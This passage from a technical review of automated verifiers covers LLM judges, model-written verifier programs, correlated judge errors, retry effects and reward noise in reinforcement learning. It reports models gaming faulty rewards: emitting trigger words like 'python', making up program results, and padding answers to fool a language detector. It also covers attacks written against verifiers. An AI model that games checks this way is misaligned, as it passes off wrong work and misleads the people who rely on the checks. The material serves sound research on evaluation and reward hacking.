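The human labels are uncertain. The Browserbase annotators agreed with the Universal Verifier about as well as with one another (Cohen's kappa of 0.58, compared with 0.53–0.57). After reading the verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their outcome judgements, nearly always from success to failure because they had missed a fault. Some of the verifier's apparent wrong rejections may therefore be human errors. But a persuasive explanation can also mislead a reader, and the annotators had the verifier's rubric from the start, so their judgements were not fully independent of it.

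Rosset and colleagues also used the Universal Verifier to assess the verifiers supplied with three web-agent benchmarks. Those verifiers accepted 23–72% of the runs that the Universal Verifier labeled as failures. On the WebVoyager benchmark, GPT-5 succeeded on 90.6% of tasks according to the benchmark's own verifier and on 71.0% according to the Universal Verifier. The true false acceptance rates are probably lower, because the Universal Verifier rejects many successful runs, so some of the acceptances counted as errors were correct.

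### Verifiers written by models

Language models can also try to design verifiers. Rosset and colleagues removed the Universal Verifier's 2,000 lines of expert-written instructions and had Claude Opus 4.6 write new ones from the same design principles. In about a day, the model produced a version that reached a kappa of about 0.55 on the in-house set, compared with about 0.7 for the expert's version. When the model started from the expert's instructions instead, it improved on them.

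*VerifierBench* tests whether models can write verifiers as programs. Nineteen models each wrote a verifier for every one of 222 tasks, which included calling software tools, serving bank and shop customers, and repairing code. For each task, the model received the same instructions and working environment as an agent solving it. The researchers then ran the programs on hidden test cases, which consisted of 1,566 valid solutions and 3,427 flawed ones. The valid solutions included different ways of completing the same task, and 798 of the flawed ones were deliberate attacks on the verifier.

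The table shows five of the models. Its rates are averages over tasks, and a crash or timeout counts as a failure to accept or reject.

| Model | Flawed solutions not rejected | Valid solutions not accepted | Attacks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.4% | 32.6% | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.7% | 32.3% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 16.8% | 29.8% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.0% | 43.2% | 0.8% |
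| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.5% | 68.3% | 4.0% |

All 19 models did worse on valid solutions than on flawed ones, so a low rate of accepted attacks can be misleading. On tasks that change records or other stored data, GPT-5.6 Sol's verifiers accepted none of the attacks but also accepted only 23.0% of the valid solutions.

GPT-6 Astra wrote the 222 verifiers described in the opening section. About a third of them rejected everything, and these caused most of the wrong rejections. If every task had equally many valid solutions, the other two thirds wrongly rejected only about 3% of the valid solutions they checked. Verifiers that reject everything also lower the average miss rate. If they made up a third of the verifiers behind GPT-6 Astra's 5.4% miss rate, the rate for the rest would be about 8%.

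In one banking task, an agent had to submit a credit-card application and record why a customer was closing an account. GPT-6 Astra's verifier rejected all nine valid test solutions because they used a query about the customer's past disputes. The query was harmless and the task permitted it, but the verifier's list of allowed tools left it out. GPT-6 Astra had tried to test the verifier on a solution of its own, which didn't use the query. The test failed because the model had already used up its allowance of test runs, and it submitted the verifier anyway.

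In other cases the model's tests passed but were too narrow to reveal the fault. For example, a verifier for a patch to Django, a toolkit for building websites, rejected permitted changes to files named `__init__.py`. The model tested it only with a correct patch to another file. To expose the mistake, the model needed to try a correct patch that changed an `__init__.py` file. More tests on the other file would not have helped, nor would incorrect patches, since the verifier was right to reject those.

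Raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from low to high barely changed its overall score. In one set-up, the number of tasks on which the model used all its test runs rose from 4 to 77 of 127, so it often had none left to check the finished program.

Existing verifiers also have faults, often in the opposite direction. The benchmark's developers dropped 45 of their initial 267 tasks because of defects in the source material. In 35 of those tasks, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

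Models also write tests to strengthen existing test suites. Gupta and Joshi cite *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026), which found that 61.9% of model-written repair tests were defective and rejected the reference patch, the fix already known to be correct. Adding such tests to a gate would make it reject correct solutions instead of accepting incorrect ones. Running each new test on the original fix, the safeguard described for software patches, exposes this fault. A new program has no such fix, so someone must first establish that at least one solution is correct.

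According to Gupta and Joshi, judges mostly err by accepting wrong outputs, while tests written by models mostly err by rejecting correct ones. But one model that scores mathematical answers accepted only 2.0% of the wrong ones and rejected 39.2% of the correct ones, and the Universal Verifier also leans towards rejection. Superficial text can also sway some judges, which matters most when the judge is used to train a model.

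### Why adding judges helps so little

If judges made independent errors, a few of them together could catch almost all flawed outputs. Suppose three judges each miss 20% of flawed outputs, and an output passes only if all three accept it. With independent errors, only 0.8% of flawed outputs would pass (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). If the judges all miss the same outputs, 20% still pass.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decide whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For example, "the shop closed at six" contradicts "the shop was open at seven". A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the majority label counted as correct. Individual models were wrong on 28–36% of the pairs.

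For any two judges, a correlation φ describes how closely their errors coincide. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both judges always err on the same pairs. The number of effective votes from *k* judges is

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

where φ is the average over all pairs of judges. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine judges had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. The first five already supplied 1.96 of these. With the same average correlation, even an unlimited number of judges could not exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

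The panel's majority verdict was right on 72.0% of the pairs, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. If the judges had made errors independently at the same individual rates, the majority would have been right on about 94%. On two similar datasets and a test of choosing the better of two answers, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. An operator would need reliable labels to identify the best judge, but using a panel instead is a poor substitute.

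Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they looked. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. If the judges' errors were independent, the expected share would be about 0.02%.

Choosing models from different companies did not stop the judges from making similar errors. The three pairs of judges with the most similar errors each combined models from two companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the closest, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the number of effective votes to 1.94. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges barely helped, even when the weights came from the correct answers. Across the four datasets, the best stable method closed only 11% of the gap to independent voting.

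Part of the shared error could come from the labels. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, and on those pairs a judge that sides with a reasonable minority counts as wrong. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges had only 2.67 effective votes. The tasks were short classifications and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so judges of code or building designs may share more or fewer of their errors.

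### Errors that become harder to spot

A panel also gives little protection if a better generator makes all its judges worse at once. Zhou and colleagues measured the rise in miss rate reported in the opening section. Their verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, failed to catch 32% of the wrong mathematical answers by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every generator had answered wrongly at least once, so a difference in problems does not explain the rise. Nearly all the other verifiers in the study showed the same pattern.

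Weak models often contradict themselves or make other obvious mistakes. A stronger model may overlook one case at the start of a solution and then reason consistently from that mistake, so each later step looks sound. Zhou and colleagues used another language model to look for superficial errors in solutions and found fewer in those from stronger models.

The verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared their answer with the one under review. This also explains many wrong rejections. On hard problems, in 39.1% of the cases where a verifier rejected a correct solution, it had made a mistake in its own. Verifiers that were better at solving problems were generally better at checking solutions. However, replacing Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o as the verifier brought little extra benefit where better checking was most needed, on very hard problems and on answers from strong generators.

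A current verifier would catch many of the errors that these older ones missed, but generators have improved too, so better verifiers alone do not show that the gap has closed. The web-agent results are consistent with the same effect in newer systems. On all three benchmarks, the supplied verifiers accepted a larger share of apparent failures from GPT-5 than from the much smaller Fara-7B. On WebVoyager, they accepted 72% of GPT-5's and 60% of Fara-7B's. On the other two, they accepted 49% of GPT-5's both times, compared with 23% and 25% of Fara-7B's. Part of the difference could arise because GPT-5 succeeds more often, so more of its apparent failures may be successes that the Universal Verifier wrongly rejected.

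## Retrying and training until the verifier accepts

The error rates reported so far mostly describe a verifier that checks one output per task. Many systems let the model try again after a rejection, as when a coding agent revises a patch until the tests pass. Each wrong attempt is another chance for a wrong acceptance, so a miss rate measured on single outputs understates how much flawed work can pass.

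### What retries do to a 5% miss rate

Suppose a model has 1,000 tasks, half of them easy and half hard. It gets an easy task right on 90% of attempts and a hard one on 1%. The verifier accepts every correct output and 5% of the wrong ones.

With one attempt per task, the model produces 450 correct outputs on the easy tasks and 5 on the hard ones, and the verifier accepts all 455. It also accepts 5% of the wrong outputs, which is 2.5 of the 50 on easy tasks and 24.75 of the 495 on hard tasks. So about 27 of the 482 accepted outputs, or 5.7%, are wrong.

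Suppose the model keeps trying until the verifier accepts an output. Each attempt at a hard task has a 1% chance of being correct and accepted, and a 99% × 5% = 4.95% chance of being wrong and accepted. Otherwise the verifier rejects it and the model starts again with the same chances. Every task eventually yields an accepted output, and for hard tasks that output is wrong in 4.95 / (4.95 + 1), or 83%, of cases. For easy tasks, each attempt has a 90% chance of being correct and accepted and a 10% × 5% = 0.5% chance of being wrong and accepted, so the accepted output is wrong in 0.5 / 90.5, or 0.6%, of cases. Averaged over both halves, 42% of the accepted outputs are wrong.

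| Attempts allowed per task | Accepted outputs | Correct | Wrong | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 482 | 455 | 27 | 5.7% |
| 2 | 553 | 502 | 51 | 9.2% |
| 5 | 632 | 519 | 113 | 18% |
| 10 | 729 | 536 | 193 | 27% |
| Unlimited | 1,000 | 581 | 419 | 42% |

The miss rate is 5% in every row. The easy tasks drop out after an attempt or two, so nearly all later attempts go to hard tasks, where a wrong acceptance is about five times as likely as a correct one. Even with a miss rate of 1%, a quarter of the outputs would be wrong after unlimited attempts. Adding judges may not lower the miss rate by much, because judges tend to make the same mistakes.

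Wrong rejections can also lead to wrong acceptances, because the model tries again after each rejection and the verifier may accept a wrong output on a later attempt. If a verifier never accepts wrong outputs, a wrong rejection only leads to another attempt. But with a 5% miss rate, a false-alarm rate of 30% would raise the share of accepted outputs that are wrong on hard tasks from 83% to 88%.

The 42% figure assumes that every wrong attempt has the same 5% chance of passing. Suppose instead that the verifier catches every wrong output on 95% of tasks and none on the other 5%, and that this split is the same for easy and hard tasks. After one attempt, 5.7% of accepted outputs are wrong, as before. Unlimited attempts reduce this to 2.7%, because every task in the first group ends with a correct output. A test with one attempt per task would give the same error rate for both verifiers.

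Real test suites probably fall somewhere between these extremes. A suite that never tests empty lists accepts every program that fails only on empty lists, no matter how often the model retries. A thorough suite for another task may accept no wrong programs.

### The limits of retrying on programming tasks

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) make this argument in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, responding to hopes that a weak model could match a strong one by retrying until its programs passed the tests. They had models write at least 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. HumanEval's own tests served as the verifier, and a much larger set of tests, HumanEval+, served as the reference judgement. They repeated the comparison on MBPP with 50 programs per task.

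Among programs that passed the original tests, those by weaker models failed the extended ones more often. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but converted decimals to whole numbers, which the original tests missed because they contained only whole numbers. The higher failure rate limits how much weaker models can gain from retrying. If a strong model's first attempts are correct more often than a weak model's accepted programs, no number of retries lets the weak model catch up. Several models in the study could not have matched GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy however many times they retried.

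Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, found that verifiers catch a smaller share of errors from strong models than from weaker ones. Both results can hold because Zhou and colleagues measured the miss rate, while Stroebl and colleagues measured the residual flaw rate, which also falls when a model writes fewer wrong programs.

The ceiling includes no penalty for wrong programs. In a second experiment, Stroebl and colleagues gave 1 point for each correct program the verifier accepted, subtracted up to 8 for each wrong one it accepted, and gave 0 when no program passed. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they report on, even though they subtracted nothing for making more attempts. When the penalty was high enough, the best choice was not to use the model at all.

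The worked example shows why the limit is so low. A second attempt at the rejected tasks adds about 47 correct outputs and 24 wrong ones, so it is worthwhile if the harm from a wrong output is less than about twice the benefit of a correct one. A third attempt adds 8 correct outputs and 22 wrong ones, so it is worthwhile only if the harm is less than 0.4 times the benefit. HumanEval has a similar split, with many tasks that a model nearly always solves and many that it nearly always fails.

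The best number of attempts varied considerably between models. With more retries, the share of wrong programs rose steeply for Llama-3.1-70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command models. For the latter, many more attempts were worthwhile when errors did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. They also found that a subset of tasks with poor tests caused most of the effect, so repairing those tests might considerably raise the limit on what retrying can achieve.

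Their reference judgement probably overstates the number of wrong programs. They point out that the true gap would be larger if the extended tests missed any faults, but in Zhang's audit of an extended MBPP suite, only about half of the programs that failed were actually wrong.

Later theory supports the ceiling and adds conditions. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), a verifier that never wrongly accepts an answer would increase the share of tasks solved after *N* attempts by at most *N* times the average miss rate. This difference is small when there are few attempts and the miss rate is low, so the ceiling matters only after more attempts. If some tasks have almost perfect verifiers, the share solved can also keep rising slowly over many attempts.

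This result concerns only correct outputs. In the worked example, five attempts yield 519 correct outputs, about five fewer than with a perfect verifier, but they also yield 113 wrong ones. *Give Up to Get More* (2026), which studies how to divide attempts among tasks, counts both the tasks solved and those that leave the queue with a wrong answer. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) adds that the result depends on the generator as well as the verifier, since no verifier can select a good answer that the generator rarely produces.

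### When the verdict is the reward

Developers also use verdicts to train models. They can train a model on accepted outputs, in which case every wrongly accepted output becomes a wrong example. They can also use *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which the model produces a group of outputs for each task and the verifier gives each one a reward of 1 if it accepts the output and 0 if it rejects it. The training algorithm then makes outputs with above-average rewards more likely. A model that only retries can find a fault in the verifier by chance but is no more likely to find it the next time, whereas training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever the verifier accepted.

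If *m* is the miss rate and *a* the false-alarm rate, a correct output earns 1 − *a* on average and a wrong one earns *m*. The difference is

*J* = 1 − *m* − *a*

A perfect verifier has a *J* of 1. When *J* is 0, correct and wrong outputs earn the same reward on average, and when *J* is negative, wrong outputs earn more.

Suppose a verifier makes *random* errors, meaning that the chance of an error depends only on whether the output is correct. If it errs 30% of the time on both correct and wrong outputs, correct outputs receive an average reward of 0.7 and wrong ones 0.3, so *J* is 0.4. No type of wrong output receives a higher average reward than any other, so the model can't gain by specialising in one. The errors average out over many outputs, and the model still learns to be correct, but more slowly.

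Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive this for a common training algorithm called GRPO. In the simplest version of their model, the share *p* of outputs that are wrong changes at the rate

d*p*/d*t* = −*η* (*J*/*σ*) *p*²(1 − *p*)²

where *η* sets the size of each training step and *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except *J* is positive, so the wrong share shrinks when *J* is positive and grows when it is negative. A lower *J* slows the change without altering where it ends, which they summarise as "rate, not fate".

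They tested this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on Python tasks and flipping verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 13% of new tasks on its first attempt. After training, it solved 20.8% with unaltered verdicts, 18.6% with a *J* of 0.7, 13.4% with a *J* of 0, and 0.16% with a *J* of −0.1.

Two verifiers had the same *J* of 0.3, but the model reached 16.0% with the one that made only wrong rejections and 14.6% with the one that made only wrong acceptances. The equation offers one explanation. While 87% of outputs are wrong, a verifier that wrongly rejects 70% of correct outputs gives few rewards, and *σ* is about 0.19. If the verifier instead wrongly accepts 70% of wrong outputs, *σ* is 0.44 and the model learns less than half as fast. Late in training the equation predicts the opposite, so even in this theory wrong acceptances are not always the more harmful error.

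The experiment supports the prediction about direction better than the one about the final result. Training stopped after 1,410 steps, when the runs with more errors were still behind, and Rad and colleagues leave open whether those runs would have caught up. Many developers add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. With this penalty, the theory predicts that the final accuracy depends on *J*, so longer training would not close the gap.

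### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Results differ when a verifier's errors depend on something the model can put into its output. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted such errors in an otherwise perfect verifier and trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Each row of the table shows how often the model from one training run answered new sums correctly.

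| Error planted in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
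| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

With the "python" error, Qwen3-1.7B ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%, far below where it started. *J* does not predict this drop. The faulty verifier never rejects a correct answer, so *a* is 0 and *J* = 1 − *m* cannot be negative, which under the equation means accuracy should at worst stop improving. But the equation assumes that every wrong output has the same chance of a reward. Here, outputs containing the word "python" were always rewarded, while outputs without it were rewarded only when the sum was right, which at first was about one time in five.

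The two keywords had such different effects because of the habits that came with them. Models rewarded for "Certainly" began their answers with the word and then mostly did the sum correctly, while models rewarded for "python" wrote a short program and made up its result. In both cases, nearly every output eventually earned a reward, so correct answers no longer had an advantage and training gave little incentive to improve. By then, the "python" models had already stopped doing the arithmetic.

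A trigger also has to appear in a model's outputs before training can reinforce it. The instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the verifier's fault did not harm it. In a larger set of runs with three-word phrases as triggers, the worst results came from phrases that were common at the start of training and tended to accompany wrong answers. When the verifier accepted "python" outputs only half the time, the models did not learn to exploit the fault.

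The miss rate at the start of training therefore predicts the outcome poorly. Egashira and colleagues tightened the verifier that accepted near misses so that it accepted them on only one side of the correct answer. The stricter verifier made fewer errors at first, but training with it gave worse results, especially for OLMo3-7B, perhaps because it pushed the model towards answers that were consistently too high or too low.

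Systematic wrong rejections did less damage, because a model can learn to avoid them. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo3-7B instead filled its answers with repeated English words, which made the language detector misclassify them. Accuracy still rose in both cases, but users would be unlikely to want either behavior.

Using a perfect verifier on every tenth training step was enough to rescue most runs that had stalled, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic, so the faulty verifier would still have accepted almost anything they wrote.

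These experiments used simple sums and artificial faults, although a model with 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern. Gupta and Joshi describe similar failures with verifiers whose faults nobody had planted. In a study by Zhao and colleagues, a language-model judge tended to approve stock openings, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In a study by Li and colleagues, training against a judge collapsed in 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems, mostly into empty answers. The failure was less severe with guidance from security scanners, which reduced alerts without making most programs more secure.

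### Checkers of mathematical answers

Much of this training uses mathematics problems with known answers. The verifier is then an answer checker, a program that finds the final answer in the model's output and compares it with the answer key. It has to treat 0.5 and 1/2 as equal, for example.

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four widely used configurations of automated verifiers in September 2026. Xin took 4,990 correct answers and rewrote them in ways that could not change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. Any rejection of a rewritten answer was therefore an error, so nobody had to judge individual cases.

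| Checker | Returned a verdict | Accepted, of those with a verdict | Accepted, of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 100% | 53.8% | 53.8% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX notation | 100% | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Text, numeric and symbolic comparison in turn | 87.3% | 100% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-Math text comparison | 100% | 95.2% | 95.2% |

Xin calls the first column *coverage*, which here means the share of answers that receive any verdict, not the share of a standard's requirements that a verifier tests. The third checker shows why coverage should be reported alongside accuracy. It was right about every equivalent answer it judged, and all its failures were crashes or similar breakdowns. It never returned a verdict on fractions that were not in lowest terms. During training, a breakdown that earns no reward has the same effect as a wrong rejection, but a developer would have to repair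 the program's parser, not its rule for comparing answers. Breakdowns can also make a checker look more accurate than it is. If it crashes on every wrong answer of some type and the auditor counts crashes as rejections, its miss rate for that type will appear to be zero.

The third checker also has the off-by-one fault mentioned in the opening section. It allows a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it accepts 10,001 when the correct answer is 10,000. Among the answers on which it returned a verdict, it rejected no correct ones but accepted 16% of those that were off by one.

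Most of the wrong rejections had trivial causes. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures of Math-Verify's LaTeX configuration. Math-Verify's two configurations disagreed on half of the rewritten answers. The range from 53.8% to 95.2% depends on the test set. Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of answer it claims to handle, and 2,000 of the original answers were artificial. On answers from existing datasets alone, the range was 57.5% to 88.3%.

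Xin did not train any models, so the audit does not show how much these errors affect training when the verifier supplies the reward. Egashira and colleagues' results suggest that a model will often just learn the format its checker accepts. But the errors can still lower performance. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which repairing naturally occurring wrong rejections raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5. They also cite a checker called xVerify, which was far more accurate than Math-Verify on fixed answers but improved results by only 0.8 points when it supplied the reward.

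### Why studies of noisy verifiers disagree

Some researchers conclude that an imperfect verifier is good enough for training, while others conclude that errors in the reward are destructive. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi find that distinguishing the types of error resolves most of this conflict.

The studies in which training tolerated verifier errors mostly involved random errors. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, and its score on a mathematics benchmark still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without the reversals. Training collapsed mostly when the model could learn to trigger wrong acceptances.

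Other errors are systematic but hard to exploit, because they are tied to particular tasks. When Zhang trained models on MBPP's weak tests, the tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on other tasks changed by only 0.2 points. Each weak test had its own gap, so the model had no single trick to learn. Zhu and Kang replaced correct answers in the answer key with wrong answers that the model itself tended to give. This did more harm, lowering accuracy by 1.5 points when they replaced 10% of the answers and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of them.

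Some results still don't fit. When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 30% of the questions, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed, although a *J* of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning. In another study of random errors, losses ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model, perhaps partly because training had a fixed length and penalised large changes.

A model can also improve when the verifier contributes nothing. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on the MATH-500 benchmark from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. The model may have improved because it had already seen the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for more than half of them, and the gains largely vanished on a newer test. Llama models gained little or got worse. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so it is unclear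 how far the tolerance for random errors extends to other models.

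## When a verifier's verdict can be relied on

The seven kinds of verifier described so far test very different things, but most of their wrong acceptances have a similar origin.

| Verifier | What it encodes | What it leaves out | Main cause of wrong acceptances | How researchers measured errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests for patches | Expected results on chosen inputs | Other inputs, readability, project conventions | Untested behaviour and unwritten norms | Maintainers' reviews, larger test suites |
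| Security scanners | Known dangerous patterns and data paths | Checks that depend on a program's purpose | No rule matches the flaw | Manual review, security tests, exploits |
| Accessibility checkers | Criteria a program can compute, such as contrast | Meaning, faults that appear only in use | Most criteria have no rule | Planted barriers, experts' labels |
| Building-code checkers | Dimensions, counts, escape routes | Goals that need an expert's judgement | Probably missing or outdated data | Experts' labels on small test models |
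| Policy solvers | Rules over chosen variables | Vague terms, whether premises are true | Faulty translation into logic | Labelled statements, reference policies |
| Proof checkers | The rules of a formal logic | Whether the statement means what its author intended | A wrong statement | Reviews of statements, known invalid proofs |
| Language-model judges | A rubric or instructions in prose | Anything the rubric omits | Misjudging errors that look plausible | Human labels, planted defects |

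Of the seven types of verifier, only language-model judges go wrong mainly in deciding whether an output meets the standard. The other six usually apply their rules correctly. They pass flawed outputs because a rule is missing or mistranslated or because the evidence is incomplete, so running the same rules more carefully would not help.

Ranking the verifiers by miss rate is misleading because of the differences in the last column. A maintainer who rejects clumsy code will find more flaws than a test that records a flaw only when an exploit breaks into a running server.

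### What a rejection and a pass each require

An output meets a standard only if it meets every requirement that applies to it, so one broken requirement justifies a rejection. If a corridor must be 1,200 mm wide and a checker correctly measures 1,100 mm, the plan fails no matter how much of the building code the checker covers. A pass shows only that the plan meets the clauses the checker covers. It would justify acceptance only if the checker's rules covered everything that matters to users, including defects that the standard does not forbid.

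This argument for trusting rejections assumes that the rule and the evidence are right and that no exception applies. Exceptions are common. A building authority may accept a narrow corridor if the design is equally safe, and a web page that fails a rule may still comply if it has a conforming alternate version. When a standard offers two ways to comply, an output that fails a test of the first may still satisfy the second, so the second needs to be checked too.

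Some of the rules a verifier checks against are mistaken. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports an audit that flagged 200 coding tasks for faults, including instructions that contradict the tests. An agent that follows such an instruction fails. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for software with formal proofs, lets an agent submit a machine-checked proof that a specification is impossible to satisfy, that several specifications conflict, or that the benchmark's own reference program breaks them. Without this option, the agent would fail because of the benchmark's mistake.

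Mistaken rejections can be frequent. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined runs that benchmarks had marked as failures. On WebArena, 21.7% of the rejections examined were of acceptable behaviour. On AssistantBench, 21.7% involved broken tasks, for example because a search engine had closed. Both figures are shares of rejections, whereas a false-alarm rate would be the share of acceptable runs that were rejected.

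Adding rules increases coverage but gives a sound output more chances to be wrongly rejected. If each of 100 rules wrongly rejects 1% of sound outputs, and these errors are independent, a gate that rejects an output when any rule raises an alarm will reject about 63% of sound outputs (1 − 0.99^100). The gate can reduce these errors by rejecting automatically only on rules whose alarms are nearly always right and sending other alarms to a person.

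### An audit that found 28 defects

*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai et al., 2026) shows how easily developers mistake a verifier's fault for a model's. Its benchmark asks coding agents to restore broken scientific software in ten tasks and to rebuild engineering and business programs from specifications in thirteen more. While building and auditing the verifiers, the researchers recorded 28 defects, all but one of which they had first blamed on the model. Of the 28, 24 made a verifier reject correct work and two made one accept incorrect work.

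Some verifiers required more accuracy than the specified method could achieve. Running the reference program through the verifier had not revealed this, because the reference answers and the scoring formulas could share the same assumptions. The researchers then found four unreachable tolerances by solving every case, following the agent's specification exactly, and recording the error.

Agreement among models exposed other defects. Three models produced identical foreign-currency figures that contradicted the reference answer, which included a scale factor the specification never defined. In another task, the researchers' own program generated the reference answers, so checking the program against them could never reveal a mistake in it. Three models produced identical logs that were one step earlier than the program's, which led the researchers to discover that its results were one step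 late. They recommend including a test whose answer someone has worked out by hand.

When several answers agree with each other but differ from the reference, that is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove the reference wrong. In one case, four programs agreed on the area of a shape, but the reference, which differed, was right. The software that generated the shape had repaired its crossing edges before measuring it, and the grading software had not. Models also share mistakes, as the panel of nine judges did.

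The more serious of the two wrong acceptances came from a fluid-flow simulation task. A 134-line program that simulated nothing could earn full marks once the researchers had renamed one of its output fields. The program evaluated formulas given in the specification and reported zero for an error measure it should have calculated. The verifier accepted that zero instead of computing the measure from the program's results. The strongest models had written actual simulators, but the task did not require one, so Liu and colleagues withdrew an earlier claim based on those scores.

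The other wrong acceptance came from a 90% pass mark. Getting 12 of the 13 circuit designs right was enough to pass, even if the verifier had proved the thirteenth wrong. A percentage threshold may suit approximate numerical results, but it makes little sense when a single failure proves an error.

People tend to investigate surprising failures and leave passes alone, so an audit that starts from failures will mostly find wrong rejections. The ratio of 24 to 2 therefore does not show that verifiers in general are too strict. *Veritas* (2026) describes audits of the official verifiers of six benchmarks. In part of this work, an AI agent read a verifier's code and wrote outputs designed to expose its faults. The audits found errors in both directions, but mostly verifiers that were too lenient.

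### How to measure a gate

Two easy checks should come before any estimate of a verifier's error rates. The first is to run the verifier on an output known to be correct. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) reports that 282 of 323 tests counted as invalid had failed because of a bug in the software that ran them. The software didn't supply the inputs that some tests needed, so those tests failed on every program, including the reference. The second check is to submit the same output twice. In the audits described in *Veritas*, a language-model judge changed its verdict on identical input in 72 of 500 tasks.

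An evaluator can estimate a verifier's miss rate by planting one known flaw in each of *n* sound outputs and counting how many pass. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance that the verifier catches all *n* independent flaws is (1 − *m*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *m* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if the verifier misses none of the flaws, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most about 3/*n*.

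| Independent flaws, all caught | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so a 1% bound would then take about 475 flaws instead of 300.

The flaws also have to be independent. Suppose a script makes 300 flaws from ten templates, and the verifier catches either all of the flaws from a template or none of them. The test then contains only ten independent results, and even if the verifier catches all ten, the upper bound on its miss rate is 26%. The flaws must also be new to the verifier. A team that adds a rule after every miss and reruns the same 300 flaws will eventually reach zero misses, even if the verifier still misses other flaws.

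Even a well-run test may underestimate a verifier's miss rate, because planted flaws can be easier to catch than real ones. People can plant only the flaws they have thought of, and they may have already written rules to catch those. A planted flaw may also contradict the otherwise sound output around it, which many of a strong model's own mistakes don't do. And if the model has revised its work until it passed the verifier, any remaining flaws are ones the verifier misses.

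Planted flaws can also be harder to detect than real ones. On the accessibility page built with deliberate failures, the best checker found a smaller share of the flaws than Deque reported for ordinary sites. The 3/*n* bound therefore applies only to flaws like those in the test.

**Expert review of accepted outputs** avoids this problem by using real flaws. Experts check a random sample of accepted outputs for any flaw that matters, including those the verifier's rules don't cover. This measures the flaw rate among accepted outputs directly, and the same bound applies. If experts find no flaws in 300 accepted outputs, the rate is probably below 1%. If they notice only 80% of flaws, the bound rises to 1.25%. Mixing in outputs with known flaws shows how many the experts miss.

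Checking a sample of rejected outputs as well as accepted ones lets us estimate both how many rejections were wrong and the miss rate. In the opening section's example, the samples would suggest that 60 of the 820 accepted outputs and 140 of the 180 rejected ones are flawed, so the gate missed 60 of 200 flawed outputs, or 30%.

Both samples should consist of fresh outputs from the current generator, because a verifier that catches a weak model's mistakes may miss a strong model's. The outputs should come from the complete process, including any retries. New samples are needed whenever the generator is replaced or trained further against the verifier.

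### When to skip human review

A measured flaw rate does not settle whether people should still check the outputs. That also depends on what a flaw costs. Let *r* be the residual flaw rate, *L* the average loss from an accepted flaw, and *C* the cost of reviewing one output. Accepting without review makes sense only if

*rL* < *C*

Suppose a wrong answer about a refund costs a shop $40 and reviewing an answer costs $2. Skipping review saves money if fewer than 5% of the accepted answers are wrong. A sample of 60 accepted answers with none wrong would be enough to show this by the 3/*n* bound.

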